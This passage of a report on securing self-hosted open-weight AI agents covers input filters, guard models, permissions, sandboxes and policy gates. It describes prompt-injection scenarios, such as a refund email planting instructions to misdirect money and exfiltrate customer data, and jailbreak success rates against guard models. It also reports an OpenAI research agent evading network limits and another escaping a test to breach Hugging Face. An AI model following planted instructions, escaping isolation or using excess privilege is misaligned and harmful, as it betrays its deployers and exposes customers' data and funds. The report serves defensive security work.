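A deployer can also make a published result obsolete by changing the model. The usual changes are fine-tuning, compression and a different prompt format, which companies mostly make for reasons unrelated to safety.

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning could weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions, because both depend on the weights it changes. Further training can also help, as it did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, but they trained the model specifically on conflicting instructions, which few companies would think to include. Suppose a company fine-tunes its email assistant on 5,000 old messages and the replies its staff wrote. In most of those examples, the right response was to do what the email asked, so the model could learn to obey strangers more readily as well as to write better replies.

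Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 218 gibibytes, compared with 61 in the compressed form that OpenAI publishes. Rounding the weights changes the model's output slightly. Most answers will stay much the same, but where the model was almost equally likely to follow or ignore an instruction, a small change might alter which it does. General quality tests could easily miss such changes.

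OpenAI releases gpt-oss already compressed, so the published results should be a reasonable guide to how the downloaded model behaves. Published results are less reliable when a deployer compresses a model or downloads a version compressed by a volunteer, because the original developer may never have tested that version.

The prompt format can change without any change to the weights. A company might switch to a harness that supports many models and converts messages between formats. If the conversion merges tool results with user messages, the model's training to prioritize one over the other no longer helps.

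The deployer also decides who can write which parts of the prompt. Two of the three attacks by Struppek and colleagues required access to the system message, and one of those also required control over the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's API allowed both. A company that builds its own product can let users write only user messages, which would block those two attacks in that form. This restriction would not have stopped the published jailbreak, which needed only the user's message.

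A company can check for all these effects by running the same attacks on the original model and the changed one. Suppose it sends both models the same 300 emails containing planted instructions, and the original follows the instructions in 9 of them while the compressed copy follows them in 21. If 3 of the emails worked on both models, then 6 worked only on the original and 18 worked only on the compressed copy. If compression had made no difference, each of those 24 emails would have been equally likely to work on either model, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The company would have good reason to think that compression had made its assistant easier to hijack.

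This requires an original that works properly. CAISI, which ran V4 Pro on cloud-based processors, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its setup. Deployers could sensibly do the same, since a misconfigured model may behave worse than its developer's results suggest, for reasons that are easy to fix.

### What a hosted service runs

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards the company uses from training to public release. Self-hosters can use it as a list of what they have to replace. The gpt-oss model card didn't provide such a list.

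OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach, uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for unusual behaviour so that it can step in. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

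After a public release, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to search past activity for customers who misuse the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI offers some of its strongest capabilities only to people it has vetted, through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) describes a similar plan for Astra's general release, in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

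| Safeguard on OpenAI's service | What an open-weight download normally includes | What the self-hoster has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | The training as it stood at release | Fresh tests after any change, and newer weights when they come out |
| Limits on files, tools and networks | Nothing | Restricted logins and isolation for the agent |
| Classifiers for requests and actions | Sometimes a separate guard model | Filters suited to the agent's job |
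| Monitoring and response | Nothing | Logs, alerts, and someone who can stop the agent |
| Investigations across accounts | Nothing | Reviews of its own agents and users |
| Vetted access to strong capabilities | Nothing | Rules on which staff and programs can use the model |
| Outside testing | Published results, if there are any | Tests of the finished system |

A company that runs its own model can't fully replace OpenAI's investigations across accounts, because it sees only what happens on its own servers, while OpenAI can notice the same pattern of misuse across many customers. This is a modest loss for an internal email assistant, because the users are known employees.

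Many companies would do better to copy the safeguards OpenAI uses for its own staff. Before releasing a new model publicly, OpenAI has employees use it and gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. This setup is much more like an office email assistant than a public chatbot is. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It then monitors everything the model produces, watching especially for attempts to send confidential information to unapproved destinations. OpenAI normally requires staff who use the coding agent to use a tool that reviews risky actions and refers them back to the user.

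Monitoring also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A small company's costs could be quite different, but it should expect to pay for monitoring as well as the processor that runs the model.

Someone also has to respond to the alerts. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A company whose only administrator is away for the weekend would probably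 take longer to stop an agent.

OpenAI's method for stopping research models is worth copying and doesn't require a large security team. Its control system cuts off a model's output at the servers that run the model, within 35 seconds of an instruction, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop their program. For the most capable research models, output also stops if the control system fails. A company that runs its own model controls those servers and can build a simpler version of this system, whereas a customer of a hosted service can only disconnect its own agent.

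### Risks that self-hosting removes

A self-hosted model lacks some of the safeguards of a hosted service, but self-hosting also removes some risks altogether. Most importantly, the company doesn't have to send its data to an AI provider. An email assistant reads contracts, medical details and complaints about colleagues. If it runs on the company's own servers, a breach at a provider can't expose those messages, and the provider can't keep copies of them.

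Some of the missing safeguards require the provider to have access that self-hosters don't want to give. OpenAI, for example, can't investigate suspicious activity across accounts without examining what its customers do. Many companies can reasonably accept this, but a hospital or law firm may have duties of confidentiality that rule it out. These organisations might choose an open-weight model even if a hosted one resisted attacks better.

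No provider can change a self-hosted model, so test results stay relevant until the self-hoster changes something. However, attackers' methods will keep improving in the meantime.

Self-hosting a model removes the provider as a place where data can leak, but an agent with access to email or the web can still send data out. A hijacked assistant can forward a confidential file to a stranger just as easily from the company's own server as from a provider's. An agent's web searches may also reveal what the company is working on. The deployer therefore still needs guardrails for the mailbox and the browser.

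A company that deploys an open-weight model still depends on others. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where many deployers download their weights. Deployers should at least confirm that the file they received matches the one the developer published.

Companies that rent an open-weight model from a hosting provider still send their data to an outside company, which may not supply the safeguards the model lacks.

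## Filters that check text and tool calls

Filters are among the easiest safeguards to add to an open-weight model, because several companies publish them for free. It is harder to choose one that detects the right thing and to decide what to do with its alarms, most of which will be false if attacks are rare.

### From a piece of text to a decision

At a given step of the agent's loop, the harness sends the filter the worker's request, the supplier's message, a proposed tool call or the final answer. To judge a tool call, the filter also needs the worker's request, because the worker may have asked the agent to send a file to an outside address.

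A filter may learn the policy it applies only through training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the written policy. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns what distinguishes the two groups.

The filter returns either a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score. If it returns a score, the deployer sets a threshold and the harness flags anything above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The threshold can differ between steps. For example, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

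When a filter flags something, the harness can drop the item, hold the action for a person to review, stop the task or only log the event. It also needs a rule for when the filter returns no verdict. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found that filters that reason before answering can reach their token limit before giving a verdict, which lets attacks through. A harness should treat a missing verdict as a flag, at least before the agent sends anything.

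Delaunay audited seven open-weight "decision models", which avoid this problem by returning probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The confidence value they return is only the highest probability rescaled, so it isn't an independent check on the answer. Some models' answers also changed when one request contained several questions, so a deployer that sets its threshold using one question should test it again after adding another to the same request.

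### Classifiers, models that read a policy, and toolkits

Small trained classifiers are the fastest kind of filter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds for its own guard model, which is short even for an agent that makes dozens of calls. But the same model took 32.75 milliseconds with different server settings, and one guard with 0.6 billion parameters was slower than another with 1 billion. Deployers should therefore measure the delay on their own hardware.

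OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a research preview in October 2025, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. The model takes a written policy and the content to classify, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label. A company could write a policy against emails that tell the assistant to forward private messages, then revise it without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short borderline examples. It suggests keeping the policy to 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000, and advises against vague words such as "usually". The model normally returns a label instead of a numerical score, so a deployer makes it stricter or more lenient mainly by rewording the policy.

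The model's accuracy depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a demanding internal test that applies several policies to each item at once and counts the item as correct only if every label is right. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the ordinary gpt-oss models. OpenAI also found that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy, so a deployer shouldn't put all its rules into one prompt.

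OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is slow and takes a lot of computing power to run on everything. For its own services, OpenAI uses small classifiers to flag content that might be relevant to a risk, then has a larger reasoning model review it. In some product launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

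A general-purpose model can also read a policy fairly quickly. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe how Uber checks requests to its customer-facing agents and the agents' answers. They chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, partly because network delays kept hosted models from reliably answering within 100 milliseconds. Its median delay was 95 milliseconds, and it approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, but also 15% of a set of general attacks. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B approved slightly fewer of those attacks but only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, which would make it useless for most companies.

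Pal and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the policy. The filter caught 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job when the policy only listed forbidden requests, and 93.5% when it used a refined list of permitted ones. The refined list also led it to wrongly block 3.6% of legitimate messages. A list of permitted requests should suit an email assistant because its job is narrow. But the tests assumed that the user was the attacker and didn't cover indirect injection or the agent's tool calls, so Uber's figures are weak evidence of how well the filter would detect a supplier's malicious email.

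Toolkits run these filters at the right points in the agent's loop. LlamaFirewall combines three checks and is in production use at Meta, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, Alignment Checks reads the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has redirected it, and CodeShield looks for insecure code. Deployers can add their own checks as text patterns or prompts. Alignment Checks was still experimental at its release, but it should suit open-weight models well because the deployer can see all the reasoning they write out.

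Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, uses NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit as a proxy, a program that sits between other programs and inspects the requests passing through. This adds checks without changing the agent's code. The examples involve a bank's customer service agent that might explain cheque fraud or help someone bake a chocolate cake. A company with an email assistant would also need to confirm that incoming emails and proposed tool calls pass through the proxy, and that a filter there looks for planted instructions.

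### Harmful content and planted instructions

Companies describe many of these products as safety or guardrail models, which makes it easy to install the wrong one. *AprielGuard* (2025) distinguishes detecting harmful content from detecting attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. It also notes that guard models divide harm into incompatible categories, which makes detailed comparisons between them unreliable.

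Nemotron 3 Content Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA introduced in 2026, mainly checks for unsafe content. It sorts content into 23 categories, including hate, violence and unauthorised advice. NVIDIA reports about 84% accuracy on tests with text and images in several languages. The company says guardrails for agents must also detect prompt injection, but the categories it names are all about content, so the filter could label a planted request to forward mail as safe.

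Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* describes an IBM model from April 2026 with 8 billion parameters. The model answers yes or no to whether a text meets a chosen criterion, and it can write out its reasoning first. Deployers can write their own criteria but should test them before relying on them. Its score for detecting faulty tool calls is higher than an earlier version's (0.79, up from 0.74), but its score on a group of unfamiliar safety tests is lower (0.79, down from 0.81).

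The tool-call check looks for calls that are invalid or don't match the user's request. In IBM's example, an agent supplies a video's ID under a parameter name the tool doesn't have. IBM designed the check to find mistakes, though it might also catch a hijacked assistant that writes to an address the worker never mentioned. The model's jailbreak criterion covers attempts to get harmful or inappropriate content, which are different from a polite request for someone's private mail. IBM has trained and tested the model only in English.

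Meta offers Llama Guard 4 to detect harmful text and images, and Prompt Guard 2 to detect attacks. According to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Prompt Guard 2 checks both user prompts and untrusted data, so a deployer can use it on incoming email.

| Filter or toolkit | Main purpose | Use against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Classifying text under a policy the deployer writes | Possible with a suitable policy, but OpenAI's accuracy tests cover content moderation |
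| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Detecting harmful text and images | Not its main purpose |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Detecting harm, jailbreaks, unsupported answers and faulty tool calls | Only indirectly, unless the deployer writes and tests a criterion for it |
| Llama Guard 4 | Detecting harmful text and images | Not its main purpose |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detecting jailbreaks and injections | Yes |
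| LlamaFirewall | Running several checks on an agent | Yes, through Prompt Guard 2 and Alignment Checks |
| NeMo Guardrails | Running the checks a deployer chooses | Depends on those checks |

Content filters do poorly at judging what an agent did. In *BraveGuard* (2026), the content guard model Qwen3-Guard was 55.3% accurate on a set of agent records, not much better than guessing. Further training on agent data raised its accuracy to 86.4%. *StepGuard* (2026) found that three content guard models did much worse than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose hosted model, at judging whole agent runs.

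Better models still struggle to judge proposed actions. *OSGuard* (2026) tests whether a guard can classify a computer-use agent's next action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. It made no errors on standard actions, but every model did badly when an ordinary-looking action was unsafe only because of the circumstances. For example, deleting a folder may be fine unless it holds the only copy of a contract.

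Checking plans can also cause more false alarms than checking inputs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that act in a physical environment. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's inputs and 18.39% when it checked the agent's plans. These agents differ from an email assistant, but the result is a reason to test a filter separately at each step where it runs.

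### False alarms on ordinary tool results

The most useful evidence for choosing an injection filter comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), in which Liu tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents receive from their tools. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without a language model or an attacker and saved the results. The benchmarks were AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted published attacks and ran the calls again.

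Some detectors never raised a false alarm on AgentDojo's tool results, but one wrongly flagged 78.5% of them and 93.1% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged just 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results, so testing it only on ordinary prose would greatly understate its false alarm rate on tool results.

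The table gives results for four of the detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
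| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Of the 15 filters, PIGuard had the best BIPIA score but was third worst at catching AgentDojo attacks. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA items. The data also included most of the attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught no more of these (52.1%) than of the attacks that weren't in the data (55.8%). Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs in the same form as their training data. Horizon-Labs' detector, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks.

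Prompt Guard 2's results vary widely between tests. It caught well over half of the attacks in both agent benchmarks, but only about 2% in *WebAgentGuard*'s (2026) test of web agents. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the harmless prompts contained language that looked like an attack, and another filter, LLM Guard, caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That could be a serious problem for a security company, whose staff write about attacks every day.

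Deployers can sometimes reduce false alarms with little effort. The detector Sheltron accepts a marker for the text's source, and marking τ-bench text as a tool result cut its false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Giving Sheltron the user's request as well made it perform worse, although its documentation doesn't describe that use.

False alarms also add up over a task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and an agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. If every flag stops the task, about 18% of harmless tasks will fail.

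### When one item in 10,000 is malicious

Suppose a large company's agents read 1,000,000 items a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day, it:

- catches 90 malicious items
- misses 10
- raises 9,999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 999,900 harmless items

That makes 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real:

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

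Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the filter is right about 99% of the time. Harmless items are so common that the small share it wrongly flags far outnumbers the attacks.

The company can change the balance by moving the threshold. These figures are also invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
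|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after the filter raises an alarm. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each one, the medium threshold creates 336 hours of work a day, enough for 42 full-time reviewers. They would see more than 100 false alarms for every attack and would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them. The high threshold needs about five hours of review but lets 40 attacks through.

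If the company dropped every flagged item, nobody would have to review them, but it would lose almost 10,000 legitimate messages a day. At the medium threshold, a milder response makes more sense. The assistant could still summarise a flagged email but would need the worker's approval before sending anything during that task. A false alarm would then take up a few seconds of one worker's time, and many flagged emails wouldn't need a reply.

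The company could also send flagged items to a slower and more accurate filter, as OpenAI does. The second filter would check about 10,000 items instead of a million, so the company might be able to afford even an expensive model. It couldn't catch the 10 attacks that the first filter missed, and it might make some of the same mistakes.

Published tests are usually too small to show whether a filter is good enough for this job. A filter that catches 90 attacks a day can raise only 90 false alarms a day, or about one for every 11,000 harmless items, if half of its alarms are to be real. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless τ-bench results. But by the 3/*n* rule for zero observed events, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms a day.

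A company can measure a filter's false alarms without any attacks. It can run the filter over 30,000 old emails, in exactly the format its agent receives, and have someone check the ones it flags. If all the flagged emails are harmless, their number divided by 30,000 is the false-alarm rate. This is probably the most useful test a small company can run before switching a filter on.

### Guard models as targets

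A company might think that a model trained to recognise unsafe content would also make a safer assistant. Cisco tested this idea in 2026 by attacking the standard and safeguard versions of gpt-oss in conversation, with no other protections:

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
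| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Cisco concluded that the safeguard versions didn't consistently resist attacks better than the standard ones. This understates the result, because attacks succeeded more often overall against the safeguard versions in every comparison. The exact rates depend on the attacks used. In Cisco's earlier study, multi-turn attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b about half as often as in this one.

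Cisco tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, so these results don't show that it is a bad filter. OpenAI recommends using the safeguard models to classify content against a policy, and the original gpt-oss models for anything users interact with. Cisco agrees that the safeguard models aren't meant for chat, but points out that anyone can download them and use them that way.

Even when a deployer uses a guard model correctly, the model still reads text written by attackers. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes in the system message and the content to be checked goes in a user message, so a malicious email could include an instruction to label it safe. OpenAI's hijacking test measures whether a model follows the system message when a user message conflicts with it. The larger safeguard model scored 0.728, compared with 0.780 for gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller one scored 0.512, compared with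 0.639 for gpt-oss-20b. This was a chat test, so it's only weak evidence about classification, but the scores don't suggest that the safeguard models' extra training made them harder to manipulate.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found that two sometimes wrote harmful material, including disinformation articles, instead of classifying the prompt. The harness should therefore accept only the exact labels it expects, treat any other output as a flag, and never pass the guard model's text to the agent.

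Filters also lose accuracy against attacks they haven't seen. The same study found that one model was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on new prompts than on public benchmarks. Adaptive attacks, which those prompts didn't include, should be harder still. Liu's detection rates also come from published attacks, and Liu describes them as upper bounds because an attacker could adapt to a particular detector. The attack designed for Claude Code's auto mode, for example, succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a few runs, compared with none in the commissioned test.

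Attackers can download an open-weight filter and test attacks on it, just as they can with the agent's model. A deployer can make this testing less useful by keeping the filter's policy and threshold private, or by training the filter further on its own data. Neither measure would stop a determined attacker, so having a filter check an assistant's email isn't a good enough reason for a company to give the assistant access to the payroll system.

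Filters are still worth having. Many attackers will reuse published attacks instead of developing new ones, and the best detectors catch most of those with few false alarms. An attacker who adapts to the filter has to find text that gets past it and still hijacks the model, which is harder than doing either alone. Failed attempts may also leave alerts in the log, giving the company a chance to notice an attack before it works.

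Filters can also check meaning, which fixed rules on actions mostly can't. A rule can stop the email assistant from writing to an unknown address, but if a worker asks it to send a fraudulent letter to an existing customer, the rule won't stop it, because the address is allowed and the fraud is only in the text.

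## Permissions, isolation and fixed rules for actions

A filter can only stop attacks it detects. Permissions, isolation and fixed rules limit what the agent can do, so they can reduce the damage even when a filter misses a planted instruction and the model follows it.

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. A customer who paid £40 by bank card writes that the item arrived broken. The email also contains a planted instruction to refund £400 to a gift card and send a list of other customers to an outside address. The filter misses the instruction, and the model tries to carry it out.

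| Control | What it checks | What it would stop here | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | What each of the agent's logins allows | The search for other customers, if the login covers only this customer's orders | Whether a refund it permits is justified |
| Read-only access | Whether a call only reads information | The £400 refund and the outgoing email, along with every honest refund | False statements in the agent's answers |
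| Allowlist | Whether the tool or recipient is on a fixed list | The email to the outside address | Why the agent is using a permitted tool or recipient |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the agent's code can reach | An attempt to copy customer files from elsewhere on the server | Misuse of the refund tool, which works outside the sandbox |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Which outside machine a connection goes to | An attempt to upload the list to the attacker's website | What a permitted connection carries |
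| Policy gate | The proposed call, against fixed rules and the shop's records | The £400 refund, because the customer paid £40 by bank card | A false claim that the item arrived broken |
| Data-origin tracking | Where each value in the call came from | A refund to a gift card number copied from the email | Planted text that influences a decision without supplying a value |

The allowlist is weaker here because the attacker is also a customer. The shop has to let the agent reply to customers, so an instruction to put the list in the reply would get past a check on recipients. The narrow login would still work, because the agent would have no list to send.

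### Narrow credentials

The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools for that repository. Companies usually grant far more access than necessary. The same paper cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

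Excess access often comes from shared accounts. *MAP* (2026) examines servers that let agents query a database. A company may set one up to produce reports but give it a login that can also change or delete records, because several services use the same account. If an attacker gets the agent to request a deletion, the database treats the request as authorised. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a similar problem in an agent that checked the identities of a financial firm's customers. The agent's tools first ran with broad permissions because the access system could not tie a login to one agent's task.

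The refund agent would have this problem too, because an ordinary database login gives access to all the orders or none. Instead of giving the agent the database password, the shop could have a small program query the database and pass the agent only the orders linked to the sender's address.

A task may have no single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For roughly 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's email, files and calendars, several sets were each as small as possible, and each allowed something the others didn't. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. In these cases, the deployer should choose the set whose extra access would do the least harm.

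Telling a model to be careful with its access is a poor substitute for removing that access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary tool temporarily failed and a more powerful one was available. The untrained model used more privilege than it needed 45.2% of the time, and 41.2% of the time when the prompt told it to consider privileges.

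The Frontier Model Forum recommends paying particular attention to agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The refund agent can do all three. Removing any one would prevent the theft of the customer list, but not necessarily the £400 refund, because an attacker needs no private data to misdirect a payment.

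### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code. A coding agent needs a tool for running commands, but the refund agent doesn't, so the shop should not give it one.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a network that blocks all traffic by default. The agent can reach only the service that looks up internet addresses, a gateway to its tools, and a short list of named outside hosts, usually including the model provider. Sandboxes typically get no outside access. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own network can leave the model provider off the list, which is a small advantage of self-hosting.

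In this design the tool servers behind the gateway store the passwords, so a hijacked agent has none to steal. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) similarly uses a relay that adds the model provider's credentials to each request. According to the paper, the main weakness of restricting connections is that the program checks where a connection goes but not what it carries. If the shop lets its agent use a file-sharing site to fetch suppliers' catalogues, the agent may also be able to upload files there.

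These restrictions make agents less productive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without restrictions. The strictest setting allowed access to only 205 internet domains, made system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest rise in cost.

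Some of this loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks were impossible under the strictest setting. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only their administrator rights, and to 65.1% under all the restrictions. The network and file limits therefore added fairly little to the loss. An email or refund agent never needs administrator rights, so it would probably lose less.

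A company can also estimate in advance how much the restrictions will reduce an agent's success. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions, the agents did about as well as before. On the 32 where Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore run its usual procedures inside the sandbox before giving the agent the job, and fix whatever breaks.

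Davidovich and colleagues measured the downsides of the restrictions, but not how many attacks they stopped. Their strictest setting also left files throughout the system readable, so it would do more to prevent tampering than to protect confidential information.

### Allowlists and policy gates

An allowlist permits certain tools, recipients or websites and blocks everything else. A policy gate can apply more detailed rules, for example by comparing a refund with the price on record.

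*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on simulated network maintenance. An agent read a ticket, log or chat message and chose one of six mock tools, including one that changed the network's configuration. The tests used three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model was tested on 80 attacks, some of which falsely claimed approval, and on ten legitimate configuration changes.

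| Defence | Unsafe actions in 240 attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Static allowlist | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The static allowlist had one rule, which blocked the configuration tool. This stopped most of the attacks but also every approved change, so a network team would soon switch it off. The rule didn't restrict reading, and all 12 unsafe actions that got past it were requests for a sensitive map of the network.

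The policy gate allowed a change only if a separate approval record matched the tool, the device and the exact change, and the maintenance window was open. An attacker could write a false approval in a ticket but couldn't edit the record. None of the attacks had a valid record, so the gate's perfect result was close to guaranteed. The result shows that the gate worked as intended, but is weak evidence of how it would perform at a company whose approval records are out of date or open to tampering. The test also stopped after one tool call, while a real agent might make dozens.

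With the same safety instructions, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 63.75%. A prompt that works well with one model may be nearly useless with another, whereas the gate applies the same rules to both.

### What a gate costs in practice

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a stricter gate, LeanGuard, on five open-weight Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote its rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The gate decides as follows:

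allow = at least one permit applies, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no evidence is missing or faulty

The gate takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from text the agent has read, so an email saying that a manager has approved the refund has no effect. The rules can also depend on past events. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof can't show that the rules are sensible, and a language model drafted some of them before people corrected them.

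For the attack tests, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but change nothing:

| Result across the five models | No gate | LeanGuard, read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

With the gate, the agents lost more than three quarters of their useful work, but the loss depended on the job. In travel, finance and legal work, they completed no tasks. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, they completed 75% of tasks with or without the gate, and the gate cut the success rate of indirect injections from 13.0% to 1.2%.

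The medical tests inflate the drop in successful indirect injections. In those tests, the gate blocked patient registration, so most later steps failed, whether harmful or not. Excluding the medical tests, successful indirect injections fell from 15.4% to 4.5%, and completed tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

Sankar and colleagues also tried rules that allowed changes under suitable conditions, using a customer service benchmark with no attackers. When the gate reported which rule the agent had broken, overall task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the retail tasks, which are closest to the refund agent's job, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. Both losses were much smaller than in the read-only setting. But they didn't test injections against agents that could make changes, so the 3.8% doesn't apply to an agent that can issue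 refunds.

Many of the blocked calls were the agents' own mistakes. Sankar and colleagues looked for a permissible correction to each of 252 calls with a wrong value and found one for 88. In 64 of those, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The shop would benefit from such a rule even if nobody attacked its agent.

Another gate, *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), compares each action with the permissions that the user's task and the company's policy provide. A web page or email can inform the agent but can't add to those permissions. AIRGuard also estimates how risky an action is, and can respond by asking the user, running the action in a sandbox or blocking it. A low risk estimate can't authorise an action that the permissions don't cover.

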